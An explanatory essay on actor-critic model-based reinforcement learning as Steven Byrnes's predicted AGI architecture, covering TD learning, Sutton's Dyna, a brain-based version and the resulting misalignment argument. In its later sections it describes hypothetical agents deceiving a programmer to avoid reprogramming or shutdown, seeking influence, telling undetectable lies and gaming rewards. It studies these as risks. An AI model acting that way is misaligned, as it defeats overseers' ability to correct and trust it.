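# Actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning as an assumed architecture for general AI

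## Reinforcement learning in brief, and the prediction about general AI

Actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning is a way of building an artificial agent that learns from reward and uses predictions of the world to decide what to do. Some arguments about the dangers of AI rest on a prediction that artificial general intelligence will be an agent of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can figure things out and get things done across domains about as well as human adults and their societies. The predicted agent has five features:

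1. A learned world model, which predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action.
2. A learned critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, a thought or a plan.
3. A planner, which uses the world model to compare possible courses of action before the agent acts.
4. A programmed reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the agent at each moment and that the developers write or fix in advance.
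5. Continual learning, meaning that the agent's parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) keep changing while people use it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, states the prediction most fully. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he assumes a design with all five features, partly because he sees it as a natural extension of systems that researchers already build and partly because he thinks human intelligence works roughly this way. A threat model is a story about how people come to develop AGI, what it looks like and what might go catastrophically wrong, so Byrnes is not recommending the design. When he shared the essay under the heading *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*, he described the design as the architecture and development path he finds most plausible. He thinks nobody yet knows what reward function would keep such an agent under human control.

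Because Byrnes is predicting this architecture rather than proposing it, he needs evidence that people are likely to build it, which is harder to find than evidence that it would perform well. But the prediction could matter a good deal even if it is more likely wrong than right, because it can be worth preparing for a dangerous design that may never be built.

In a later piece, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes the brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, with innate drives such as pain and hunger in place of the programmed reward function. He guesses that brain-like superintelligent AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later. He declines to say exactly where AGI begins. He regards brain-like AGI as a profoundly different class of algorithm from large language models (LLMs),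 which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then usually adjust with further training, including reinforcement learning.

### Reward, value and the TD error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical scores, called rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current situation, or state. The world then moves to a new state, and the reward function calculates the reward. This function can be very simple. Byrnes's examples include checking whether someone is pressing a reward button and checking whether the agent has printed the right answers to some maths problems.

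The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, not just at the next step. The usual measure of the long run is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step contributes 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite for an agent that runs with no set end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

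The value of a state is the expected return for an agent that starts there and carries on behaving as it currently does:

V(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s]

A state can have a high value even if reaching it brings no reward. Suppose a commuter walks from home to a bridge, then to a square, then to the office, and the only reward is 10 for arriving at the office. With γ = 0.9, the square has a value of 10, the bridge 9 and home 8.1. The bridge's value comes entirely from the later reward at the office.

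An agent does not start out with these numbers and has to estimate them. The standard trick uses the fact that the return from one state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the state after it. A correct estimate V(s) should therefore match, on average, the reward r that the agent now receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

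δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

TD learning then moves the old estimate a little way towards the better one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α scales each correction. If all of the commuter's estimates begin at 0 and α = 0.5, then on the first walk δ is 0 until the office door, where it is 10 and the estimate for the square rises to 5. On the second walk, the step from bridge to square gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the bridge rises to 2.25. The estimate for home first rises on the third walk, to about 1. After many walks, the estimates approach 10 for the square, 9 for the bridge and 8.1 for home.

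The agent can correct itself at every step without waiting for the final outcome, although each correction relies on another estimate that may itself be wrong. An agent that learns continually, perhaps for years and with no set end, can hardly do without a method like this.

### Actor and critic

The critic, also called the value function, holds these value estimates but does not choose actions. The actor, or policy, is the learned part of the agent that proposes or selects them. In an actor-critic system, the same TD error trains both parts. Training adjusts the critic's estimate to make δ smaller next time. For the actor, a positive δ means that things went better than estimated and makes the action more likely in that situation, while a negative δ makes it less likely. The commuter's turn towards the bridge can therefore be reinforced long before the office comes into view, even though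 the turn itself earns no reward.

A planner can simulate a course of action only so far, so an agent that plans also uses the critic to estimate how good the simulated stopping point is. In the design that Byrnes assumes, the world model predicts what a plan would lead to, and the critic evaluates whether that would be desirable. He treats the planner and actor as a single module.

### A closed bridge

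The learning described so far is model-free. The agent learns which situations and actions lead to reward, but it has no separate knowledge of how its actions change the situation. A model-based agent also has a world model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and usually the reward. It can learn much of this model from experience that brings no reward.

Suppose a barrier closes the bridge. The model-free commuter still tends strongly to head for it and still values it highly, and only failed attempts weaken the tendency and the estimate. The commuter then has to find another route to the office by chance, and credit for that route has to spread back towards home over repeated walks, as it did the first time.

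The model-based commuter changes one item: the bridge no longer leads to the square. If a Sunday stroll once taught her that a canal path runs from home to a park, and that the park opens onto the square, she can put the pieces together and set off. The detour has one more step than the old route, so from home it is worth 7.29 instead of 8.1, which is still far better than standing at a barrier. She has never walked to work that way before. (If the canal has flooded since Sunday, of course, her map will send her into the water. Planning is only as good as the model, and it costs computation that a habit does not.)

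An agent can use a world model in two ways, and it can do both. In decision-time planning, the agent searches with the model when it has to make a choice, as the commuter does when she stops at the barrier and thinks through the other routes. MuZero, a program that plays board games and video games, works this way. When training in imagination, the agent generates sequences of events with its model and uses them to improve the actor and critic. The commuter would rehearse walks in her head the evening before and then follow her improved habits in the morning. Dreamer, a family of agents, learns this way.

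The prediction about AGI leans towards planning at decision time, since Byrnes assumes an agent that makes foresighted plans to reach goals. An agent that uses its world model only to train in imagination may run just the actor when it acts. Success with one method is therefore only indirect evidence for the other.

### Dyna

Richard Sutton had already combined learning, planning and acting around 1990, in a design he named Dyna. *Learning from experience*, a profile of Sutton by Amii, the Canadian AI institute where he is a fellow, also lists the theory of TD learning and the actor-critic class of algorithms among his contributions, so much of the vocabulary above comes from his work.

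Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) proposed merging trial-and-error learning and planning into one process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. A companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes the loop for the actor-critic version. The agent first decides whether the next step will be real or hypothetical. It picks an action with its policy and obtains the next state and the reward, either from the world or from the model. After a real step, it updates the model. After either kind of step, it computes the TD error and uses it to adjust both the critic and the actor. The loop repeats indefinitely.

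Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, averaging over 100 runs. With 100 hypothetical steps, the agent had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. The agent with no hypothetical steps learned only one more square of the route on each early trip, working back from the goal. The planning agent also learned only one square on its first trip, but partway through the second it had worked out, by rehearsal alone, a route reaching most of the way back to the start.

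Dyna belongs with training in imagination, although Sutton calls what it does "execution-time planning", by which he meant that planning goes on while the agent is running. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), he says explicitly that no planning comes between perception and action.

Sutton also tested a version of the commuter's closed bridge, with mixed results. Three Dyna agents, each taking 10 hypothetical steps per real step, spent 1,000 steps in a maze with a short path to the goal. Sutton then blocked that path, opened a longer one and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps. Two of the agents used Q-learning, which stores a value for each pairing of state and action instead of keeping a separate actor and critic. They reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. The actor-critic agent earned almost no further reward, even though it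 also had a learned world model.

Part of the explanation is that the longer path had not been open before, so no agent's model included it. The agents had to discover it by exploring, whereas the commuter already knew her alternative route from a Sunday stroll. Another likely cause, for the actor-critic agent, is that it chose its imagined actions with its existing policy and so may have kept rehearsing a route that no longer existed, while the Q-learning agents imagined actions at random. Whatever the exact cause, the experiment gives reason to doubt that an agent will adapt to changes in the world just because it has a world model. The agent also has to find out what has changed and consider actions outside its habits.

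In a second test, Sutton started agents in a maze with only a long path, then opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the long path unchanged. The only agent that found the shortcut received a bonus on top of the ordinary reward for each action, which grew with the square root of the time since it had last tried that action. Its rate of reward was slightly lower before the shortcut appeared because it spent time exploring. Byrnes expects AGI developers to write drives for novelty into their reward functions for much the same reason that the bonus helped here.

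Dyna already had a learned world model, a learned critic and a reward function fixed in advance, and it never stopped learning. It also planned, though in the background rather than at the moment of choosing an action. It was far from general intelligence. The mazes were small enough for the agent to keep everything in tables, and the agent always had its exact position. Sutton regarded these as limits of his results, not of the architecture. A general agent could not list every possible situation in a table. Its model would have to describe situations in an internal representation, a latent state, rich enough to cover people, arguments and half-finished projects, and its critic would have to assign values to situations described this way. The prediction is that some version of Dyna's combination can be made to work at this scale, and that people will build general AI this way before they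 build it another way.

The evidence for or against this prediction includes arguments about what general intelligence requires, theorems about what capable agents must have learned, experiments on artificial agents, studies of the brain, researchers' published designs and forecasts, and observations of today's language models. No single kind of evidence can settle the matter, because the prediction concerns both what would work and what people will choose to build, and a result about one can leave the other unresolved.

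## The architecture as Steven Byrnes describes it

Byrnes has described the agent he expects in two main versions. The earlier one, from March 2021, is a four-box diagram of an artificial agent. The later one, which he first published in 2022 and was still revising in June 2026, describes the human brain. He thinks future programmers could build an AGI on the same principles as the brain. The two versions mostly match, but the brain version has some machinery that the diagram lacks, and in it Byrnes uses the word "reward" in an unusual way.

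### Four boxes

The diagram in *My AGI Threat Model* has three learned parts along the top: the world model, the critic and a combined planner and actor. The reward function is in a separate box underneath, and the programmers decide what goes in it.

The planner proposes a course of action for the world model and the critic to assess. After the agent acts, the reward function scores what happened, and a learning rule uses the score to correct the critic. Byrnes assumes this rule will be something like TD learning, extended to handle flexible plans and abstract concepts.

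The reward function and the critic take different inputs. The reward function reads whatever the programmers connect to it, such as a button or a classifier run on the camera feed. The critic reads only the latent state of the world model, so it can evaluate only what the agent can already represent. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football because football is a concept in her world model. She cannot like a pattern of sights and sounds that she has never conceived of, even if she would enjoy coming across it, so she cannot plan to bring it about. But she can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no innate detector of pain or pleasure could tell an infinite universe from a finite one.

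A general agent needs a critic of this kind because the raw input often leaves out what matters. Byrnes points out that "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" and "she is writing down a bunch of funny symbols" may describe the same camera image, yet an agent trying to solve the equation should value them differently. Planning also requires such a critic, because situations that have not happened yet have no camera image to evaluate, only the world model's representation.

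Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Byrnes had made it sound as if the critic would attach a separate value to every concept. Demski thought separate values would suit a system that reasons explicitly with probabilities, whereas a neural network would more naturally produce one value for its whole internal state. Byrnes accepted the point and said he had been thinking of more brain-like networks, which break a situation into pieces. The prediction requires only the weaker claim that the value depends on how the agent understands its situation.

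### Thinking as a kind of acting

The planner's options include thoughts as well as movements. A mathematician looking at a differential equation might consider differentiating both sides, or might suspect that linear algebra would solve it. Byrnes treats choosing to think one of these thoughts as the same kind of decision as choosing to move an arm. There are far too many possible thoughts to try them all, so the agent needs one part that proposes thoughts and another that has learned which ones tend to be useful in which situations.

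He made this argument in reply to a reader who suggested that a world model alone might be enough. The reader argued that if a system can predict what a good mathematician would write next, it can do mathematics without a planner or a critic. Byrnes doubted in 2021 that such a system would get far beyond the ideas in its training data unless it also used reinforcement learning to learn which ways of thinking work. The reader answered that a system would be better at predicting a person with good ideas if it could tell good ideas from bad ones.

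This answer is somewhat persuasive, because predicting a skilled person accurately may require much of the judgement that Byrnes assigns to the critic. A system could therefore develop something that works like a critic even though nobody built one or trained it on rewards. Byrnes gives a good argument that general intelligence needs the critic's function, but the argument doesn't show that it needs a separate critic.

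### What the critic evaluates

A critic can judge the end of a long imagined plan or just the next step, and Byrnes thinks the brain does both. Suppose he puts on his shoes because he imagines being back home in ten minutes, eating candy from the shop, and judges that outcome to be good. After many trips, putting on the shoes may come to feel promising even when he doesn't imagine the candy, because he has stored the judgement that good things tend to follow. Byrnes sees these as two ends of a continuum. A person can also plan how to reach a situation she has learned to value, even if it brings no immediate reward.

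Byrnes at first blurred the difference between reward and value, and Demski corrected him with the example of a slide. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide brings a high reward now but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes agreed that the critic should not simply copy the reward function.

Demski also argued that an agent with direct access to its reward function could add up the rewards along an imagined plan and would not need a critic. Byrnes replied that a real agent has to predict what its reward function will do, which may be hard if, for example, the reward depends on whether a person will be pleased. The agent would also still need the critic to estimate the rewards that come after the imagined plan ends. The usual method is therefore to add the predicted rewards during the plan to the critic's estimate for the point where the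 plan ends, with discounts for delay.

### Two plans and a disappointment

Suppose an agent has a discount factor γ of 0.9 and is comparing two plans. Plan L should bring no reward for two steps and then lead to a state that the critic values at 10. Plan R should bring a reward of 1 immediately and nothing on the second step, and then lead to a state valued at 6. The scores are:

L: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

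R: 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86

The agent chooses L. The first two steps go as predicted, but at the final state it receives a reward of only 4 and the episode ends, so nothing further will come. The TD error is:

δ = 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −6

With a step size α of 0.5, the critic's value for that state falls from 10 to 7. The next time the agent compares the plans, L scores 0.81 × 7 = 5.67, less than R's 5.86, and the agent switches to R.

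In both decisions, the reward function produced a number only after the agent had acted, and that number affected the next decision by changing the critic. Byrnes describes the reward function as something like an outside party who "swoops in from time to time" and edits what the agent is trying to achieve. Between edits, the agent pursues whatever its critic currently rates highly, which may not be what the reward function would score highly.

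One edit may not be enough to change the agent's decision. The agent chooses L over R as long as the critic values L's final state above about 7.23. If the reward had been 6, the value would have fallen only to 8, L would have scored 6.48, and the agent would have chosen L again, even though L was worth only 4.86. A second reward of 6 would have lowered the value to 7 and changed the decision. The agent has also never checked its estimate of 6 for R's final state, which could be just as wrong.

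Reward can also change a plan by changing the agent's world model, which the example leaves out. After its disappointing trip, a model-based agent can update its world model to predict a reward of 4 at the end of L. If it then imagined one step further, it would score L at 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 without using the critic's estimate for the final state. The further an agent can reliably simulate, the less it depends on its critic. But an agent trying to design a new microscope cannot simulate every step until the microscope works, so it will need a critic to estimate whether a half-finished design is promising.

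### Learning while in use

Byrnes assumes that the world model, critic and planner all keep learning after deployment, and he considers this unavoidable.

In the first example, an AGI learns a new idea in a conversation and has to be able to refer back to it from then on, so its world model has to change. In the second, the idea is "try differentiating both sides of the equation". The agent has to learn when this helps and when it wastes time, so the critic has to learn the idea's value in different contexts. In the third, the agent divides a problem into parts. The critic already assigns a high value to a better microscope, and the planner notices that a smaller laser would make one possible. The smaller laser then needs a high value of its own, so that the agent can start planning how to get it.

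Demski was not convinced. He thought in 2021 that the field was moving towards training systems on large amounts of data and then fixing their parameters before use. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had persuaded many researchers that a system trained on sufficiently varied data would learn how to learn, and could then pick up new ideas without changing its parameters. Demski found the two critic examples more interesting than the conversation example, but he thought new architectures might handle them too. Another reader suggested that developers could get much the same effect by retraining and re-releasing a system often enough. Byrnes acknowledged that many reasonable people agree with Demski.

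The examples show that a general agent must keep what it learns and build on it, but they are less convincing as evidence that its parameters must change. The agent could store the new idea from the conversation in a file and reread it later. A critic with fixed parameters might also rate the smaller laser highly once the agent represents it as the way to a better microscope, because the critic would have been trained on many cases in which a means to a valuable end was worth having.

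The equation is harder to handle this way, because a sense of when to differentiate both sides comes from many attempts and is difficult to write down in notes. If AGI has to acquire many skills like this on the job, Byrnes's case for continual learning is fairly strong. Its strength depends on how much of the skill an agent can acquire before release and how much it can get from rereading its own records.

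### One long life from random weights

By default, Byrnes pictures the agent going through a single, extremely long episode. An episode is a stretch of experience after which the agent starts afresh, such as one game of chess. This agent, like a human, would have no such restarts in its life. Its three learned parts would begin with random parameter values and learn a common-sense understanding of the world from scratch, as Byrnes thinks the learning parts of the brain do.

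This is less central than the five features, and Byrnes says that several shorter episodes would also be fine and not much affect his argument. But the picture shows a problem for the programmers. They write the reward function before the agent has learned anything, when its world model contains no concept of a microscope, a person or a lie. The agent learns these concepts later, in a form that nobody has labelled. The problem is how a function fixed at the start can respond sensibly to thoughts about things that the agent could not yet represent.

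Evolution faced a similar problem, because genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of neurons will come to represent a particular food or friend in a given brain. Much of Byrnes's later version of the architecture is his account of how evolution solved this problem.

### The brain version

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, and it starts with no knowledge and learns over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired by the genes and is the source of the innate drives. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls this division a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain to train different parts of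 the cortex, and so was likely to favor the idea. Byrnes presents the account as his current belief and does not claim that neuroscientists agree on it.

The parts correspond roughly to the boxes of the 2021 diagram:

| 2021 diagram | Brain version | Where Byrnes places it | Learned or innate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, planner and actor | Thought Generator | Roughly the cortex | Learned |
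| Critic | Thought Assessor that guesses valence | Much of the striatum | Learned |
| No counterpart | Other Thought Assessors, for signals such as cortisol and goosebumps | Parts of the amygdala, lateral septum and nucleus accumbens | Learned |
| Reward function | Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Mostly innate |

The Thought Generator produces a thought. Byrnes uses "thought" broadly, for whatever the cortex is doing at the time, such as making a plan, recalling a memory or whistling a tune. What a person sees and what she knows about the world limit the thoughts she can have. If there is no cat on her desk, she cannot think that she is looking at one there, though she can imagine one, which is a different thought. The Thought Generator chooses among the thoughts these limits allow, and reinforcement learning trains it to choose better.

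The Thought Assessors then evaluate the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each predicts one signal that the Steering Subsystem will send. If the thought is "I'm going to eat candy right now", one can predict a sweet taste before any candy is in sight. Another estimates the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall. Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard.

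The scorecard is his answer to the problem of the unlabelled world model. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of candy and does not need one, because the entry for an expected sweet taste always arrives at the same place and means the same thing. The Thought Assessors learn which thoughts should raise that entry. In Byrnes's example of kittens shivering in cold rain, the neurons that represent the kittens help a person recognise the scene and reason about it. They also supply information to a Thought Assessor that has learned to predict crying, so she can bring on tears by imagining the kittens, without the genome having to specify anything about kittens.

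The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses, which can detect pain, hunger, tastes and the sight of a slithering snake. It then releases hormones, triggers reflexes and sends back signals that train the Thought Assessors. It also sets the thought's actual valence. If the valence is very positive, the thought grows stronger, stays in mind, brings up further thoughts and can take control of the muscles. If the valence is very negative, the brain discards the thought and the Thought Generator comes up with another.

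A person can compare two plans in this way by thinking of one after the other. She thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead. If the café seems better, that thought stays, and if it seems worse, it fades and the gym may come back to mind. Byrnes thinks some competition also happens in parallel while a thought is forming. But he argues that a fully formed thought involves activity across practically the whole cortex, so two at once would need the same neurons to be in different states.

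The planner in this version therefore repeatedly proposes a plan, judges it, and keeps or discards it. The agent with plans L and R scored both and picked the one with the higher score. A brain-like agent would think of L, find it attractive, and perhaps start on it. It would consider R only if R came to mind, so it might settle for a decent plan because a better one never occurred to it.

### Defer and override

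In the fifth post of his series on brain-like AGI, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes explains how the Steering Subsystem can judge a plan whose benefits lie in the future, even though it understands so little. He thinks that most of the time it accepts the Thought Assessor's guess, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". Sometimes it has information of its own and replaces the guess with a different value, which he calls "override mode".

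Byrnes introduces the idea with the example of digestive enzymes. An animal digests food faster if it starts producing enzymes before it eats, so it benefits from a circuit that predicts when food is coming. Normally the predictor's output sets how much enzyme the body makes. If the animal is already eating and has too little enzyme, hardwired circuitry overrides the predictor and raises production. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has appeared, the circuitry overrides the predictor and lowers production.

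The final signal also trains the predictor, whether the circuitry defers to the predictor or overrides it. When the circuitry defers and the situation isn't changing, the predictor is trained on its own output, so there is no error and it learns nothing. An override produces an error that corrects the predictor. After enough experience, upward and downward overrides should be about equally common, which means the predictor is about right on average.

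Valence works the same way. Suppose Byrnes is downstairs and feeling cold, and he thinks of putting on a cosy sweater. He spends thirty seconds walking upstairs, and nothing pleasant happens on the way. The Steering Subsystem receives no evidence about how things are going, so it uses the Thought Assessor's positive guess, and he keeps walking. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits respond to the warmth and softness and override the guess with a positive value. This trains the Thought Assessor to respond positively to the idea next time.

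Learning can also skip the intermediate steps. In the commuter example, tabular TD learning spread value back from the office one place at a time over repeated trips. Byrnes points out that the idea of getting the sweater stays in his mind from when he thinks of it until he pulls the sweater on. The pleasure can therefore attach directly to the idea in a single step, however many stairs there are. For an agent with projects that last for weeks, this would be a great advantage over passing credit back through every intervening moment.

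The Steering Subsystem can also override the valence guess based on another entry on the scorecard. For example, an animal short of salt may have a bad valence guess for something that has always been unpleasant, while another Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem can combine that prediction with its own information about the salt shortage and judge the situation promising.

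### Departures from textbook reinforcement learning

Byrnes says openly that this differs from the usual theory. The textbook TD rule moves the estimate V(s) towards this target:

target = r + γV(s′)

In his version there is a switch in place of the sum. Leaving discounting aside, as he does, the target is one of two things:

target = V(s′) when the Steering Subsystem defers

target = g when it overrides

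g is the Steering Subsystem's own evaluation of how good things are. The textbook critic learns to predict the sum of all future rewards, whereas the switching critic learns to predict the next override, whenever it comes.

Byrnes argues for the switch using the example of a stubbed toe. Suppose the pain counts as −1 for each second. Then 20 seconds of pain adds up to −20, and 40 seconds adds up to −40. But Byrnes does not remember the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he would not know which was which. A switching critic's estimate would be −1 in both cases. He concedes that this does not rule out the textbook version, because each version can imitate the other if the reward can depend on the current value estimate.

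In some tasks, the two rules give the same result. AlphaGo, the Go program, receives a single reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game, so the sum of future rewards equals the next reward. The agent that was disappointed by plan L would also learn the same thing from either rule, because the 4 came last. It expected 10, so the error is −6 whether the 4 is a reward or an override.

The meaning of "reward" changes along with the rule. In a textbook, the reward is what the agent receives at this moment, and the critic estimates future rewards. When Byrnes uses the word for the brain, he means the value the critic should have right now, which reflects both the animal's present circumstances and its prospects. This is closer to the whole textbook target than to r. He expected this usage to confuse readers and now more often uses "valence".

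Byrnes's account of the brain also differs from textbook reinforcement learning in that rewards depend on what the animal is thinking, not only on the state of the world and the animal's action. The Steering Subsystem reads the scorecard, which is an evaluation of a thought, so a change of thought can change the reward even if nothing outside the animal has changed.

Byrnes does not think the switch is part of the "secret sauce" of animal intelligence, and he expects the real brain to do something in between, such as taking a weighted average of the guess and its own judgement. He says he has only worked through the circuit in his head, not simulated it. Sutton, by contrast, had agents that learned their way around small mazes. The brain version may describe motivation well, but engineers could not yet build a system from it, and nobody knows how hard the missing parts will be to invent.

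### Why he expects this design

*My AGI Threat Model* gives three reasons for assuming this architecture. First, it looks like a natural extension of systems researchers are already building, such as MuZero. Second, Byrnes thinks human intelligence works more or less this way. If he is right, we can be confident that the architecture is a realistic path to AGI, whereas every other path is more uncertain. Third, two groups may reach it, machine learning researchers by improving their own systems and neuroscientists by working out how the brain learns.

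The second reason is the most important. If human intelligence is a case of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, then some algorithm of this type can produce general intelligence, and nobody can yet point to a comparable working example for the alternatives. But this does not show that people will discover the algorithm soon, or before they find a different way to build AGI.

The third reason depends on the second. If the brain works in some other way, neuroscience will lead researchers to a different architecture, and only one of the two routes to this one will remain. Byrnes claims only that the extra route makes this architecture more likely on the margin.

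The first reason does not depend on any claim about the brain. Its weakness is the word "natural", because MuZero can be extended in many directions. Researchers might drop the critic, stop the learning at release or replace the programmed reward. The case for this particular extension has to rest on either the advantages of each feature or the trend in what researchers build.

Byrnes's essay assumes that we will end up building this kind of AGI. In the comments, he makes a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. He says that the design could work, that people in both fields are actively developing it, and that we should assume there is some chance they will succeed.

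### How much counts as brain-like

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AGI whose algorithm uses principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. It does not need a body or artificial neurons that behave like real ones. He mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body does prove essential, he thinks programmers could supply a virtual body or virtual hormones.

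A brain-like AGI need not have human motives either. Its programmers could put any reward function in the source code, so the AGI could learn and plan much as people do while having motives that no person has ever had.

Byrnes's definition of brain-like algorithms also requires them to be capable of every intelligent behaviour of people and human societies. A brain-like system would therefore be an AGI by definition, but it is not known whether anyone will find an algorithm that meets that definition.

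He also uses the label "model-based reinforcement learning" broadly, in what his June 2026 revision calls a very minimal and literal sense. The brain has a model because it can predict that jumping in a lake will make a person wet. It does reinforcement learning because a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again, and she will then use her model of the world to avoid touching it. The brain thus learns from trial and error what to aim for and uses what it already knows to search for a way to get it. He thinks the brain probably does not qualify as "reinforcement learning", "model-based" or "actor-critic" if those terms refer only to the specific frameworks in today's textbooks.

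This protects the comparison with the brain from technical objections, but it also makes the prediction easier to satisfy. Almost any capable agent that learns from its mistakes and thinks ahead would count as model-based reinforcement learning in the minimal sense. That might include a language model trained with reinforcement learning that reasons about its options before acting, even though Byrnes puts language models in a different class. The five features are a stricter test. A system that learned from reward and planned with a learned model, but whose parameters stayed fixed after deployment, would meet the minimal definition but lack one of the five features.

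## What the misalignment argument needs from each feature

In outline, Byrnes's argument gets from the architecture to a catastrophe in four steps:

1. The agent makes foresighted plans to bring about whatever its critic rates highly.
2. The critic's ratings differ from what the developers wanted.
3. With most such mistaken goals, a capable planner finds it useful to stop people from shutting it down or changing its goals, and to gain money and influence.
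4. The developers cannot reliably find and repair the problem before it does irreversible harm.

The critic's ratings can go wrong in two ways. The reward function may not match what the developers intended, which Byrnes calls outer misalignment, or the critic's predictions may not match the actual reward, which he calls inner misalignment.

His argument also depends on some assumptions that have little to do with the design, so someone could accept the whole architecture and still doubt them. For example, he assumes that many groups will be able to build such agents, that nobody will have an easy, low-risk way to test a proposed fix, and that no safer kind of AGI will be ready in time.

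### Plans that take the programmer into account

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes calls this agent "obviously goal-directed by design", because its planner exists to find courses of action that the critic rates highly. He therefore considers researchers' long debate about whether a trained AI would have goals moot in this case. The agent can be dangerous without malfunctioning, and Byrnes has said elsewhere that his main worry is the model-based machinery working as we would normally expect.

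*The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI (last revised in January 2026), gives an example. An agent that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open her laptop to reprogram the agent. It considers letting her. Its world model predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, so the critic rates the idea low and the agent drops it. It next considers tricking her. Its world model predicts that it would then keep working and perhaps find a cure, so the critic rates this idea higher and the agent keeps it. The agent protects itself even though its reward function contains nothing about survival. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different goals can lead to the same few intermediate goals.

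The example requires more of the world model than the architecture guarantees. The agent has to know that the programmer exists, that her laptop can be used to change the agent, and that people can be fooled. A learned model of a chessboard includes none of this. The agent's world model is broad enough because the agent is assumed to be an AGI, not because the model is learned.

The agent also has to care about the fairly distant future, since influence and money take time to become useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the hundredth step counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its original value, so an agent would have little reason to protect itself in order to get it. Byrnes thinks an AGI without long-range goals would achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon outcompete the developers who built it. This may be right, but it is a claim about competition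 rather than planners.

In 2021, he argued that most possible critics would lead to instrumental convergence, because most concepts, such as those picked at random from a dictionary, refer to something an agent could make more of without limit. This is not very convincing, since training does not pick goals at random. His example of a near miss is more convincing. A programmer who cares about climate change tries to build an agent that does what she wants. The agent should work on climate change only because she wants it to, but it may come to want climate change solved for its own sake. It would then have a reason to resist her if she changed her mind.

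### Rewards written before the concepts exist

Since the developers write the reward function before the agent has learned any concepts, they cannot write it to give reward when people flourish. They have to reward something they can measure, which will sometimes differ from what they want. One of Byrnes's examples is an AI that learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game.

A sufficiently intelligent agent would understand that its developers had not meant this, but in the assumed architecture that understanding is in the world model, while the critic determines what the agent wants. Byrnes explains the difference in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) with two examples. Being told that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes his beliefs but not his desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives him a new desire. An agent could therefore learn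 exactly what its developers intended without coming to want it.

This step requires the world model and critic to be separate. Byrnes says that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects a single learned structure that holds both beliefs and desires. Such an agent might still fail to adopt its developers' intentions, but one could not infer this from the diagram.

Byrnes also expects the learning parts to approach AGI while the reward functions are still crude, except for additions such as curiosity that make the agent more capable. He expects this because far more people work on the learning parts than on safe reward functions, and because a simple reward for correct answers to maths problems is enough to get publications and funding.

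### How the critic and the reward come apart

The critic can rate ideas that the reward function has never scored, such as the idea of an infinite universe. A general agent has to evaluate new ideas, but these are the ideas the critic has the least evidence about. Byrnes describes five overlapping ways in which the critic can go wrong.

**Ambiguous rewards.** Suppose an agent tells 20 lies in training, and its supervisors catch every one and give it a reward of −1 each time. The critic may learn that lying is bad or that getting caught lying is bad, and both lessons fit all 20 cases. The agent then thinks of an undetectable lie that would bring a benefit worth 0.5. A critic that learned the first lesson would value this lie at −0.5, while one that learned the second would value it at 0.5.

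**Wrong credit assignment.** When a reward is surprising, the learning rule attributes it to a thought, which may be the wrong one. Byrnes imagines that Tessa punches him in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. He would then become nervous around Jessa.

**Conflicting desires.** Byrnes likes both candy and being healthy. When he isn't hungry, he can throw out all his candy and make it harder to buy more, so that his wish to be healthy wins later too. Developers who aim for a balance of motives might likewise get an agent in which one motive has shut out the others. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the related possibility that desires about future outcomes will eventually suppress desires to be honest or helpful.

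**Changed concepts.** An agent might want to do what its programmer wants, and at first think of her as having one consistent set of wishes. If it later learns that her wishes conflict and vary with context, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. Byrnes calls this an ontological crisis. He points out that it could happen after seven years of scrupulously helpful behavior, because the agent read a philosophy book.

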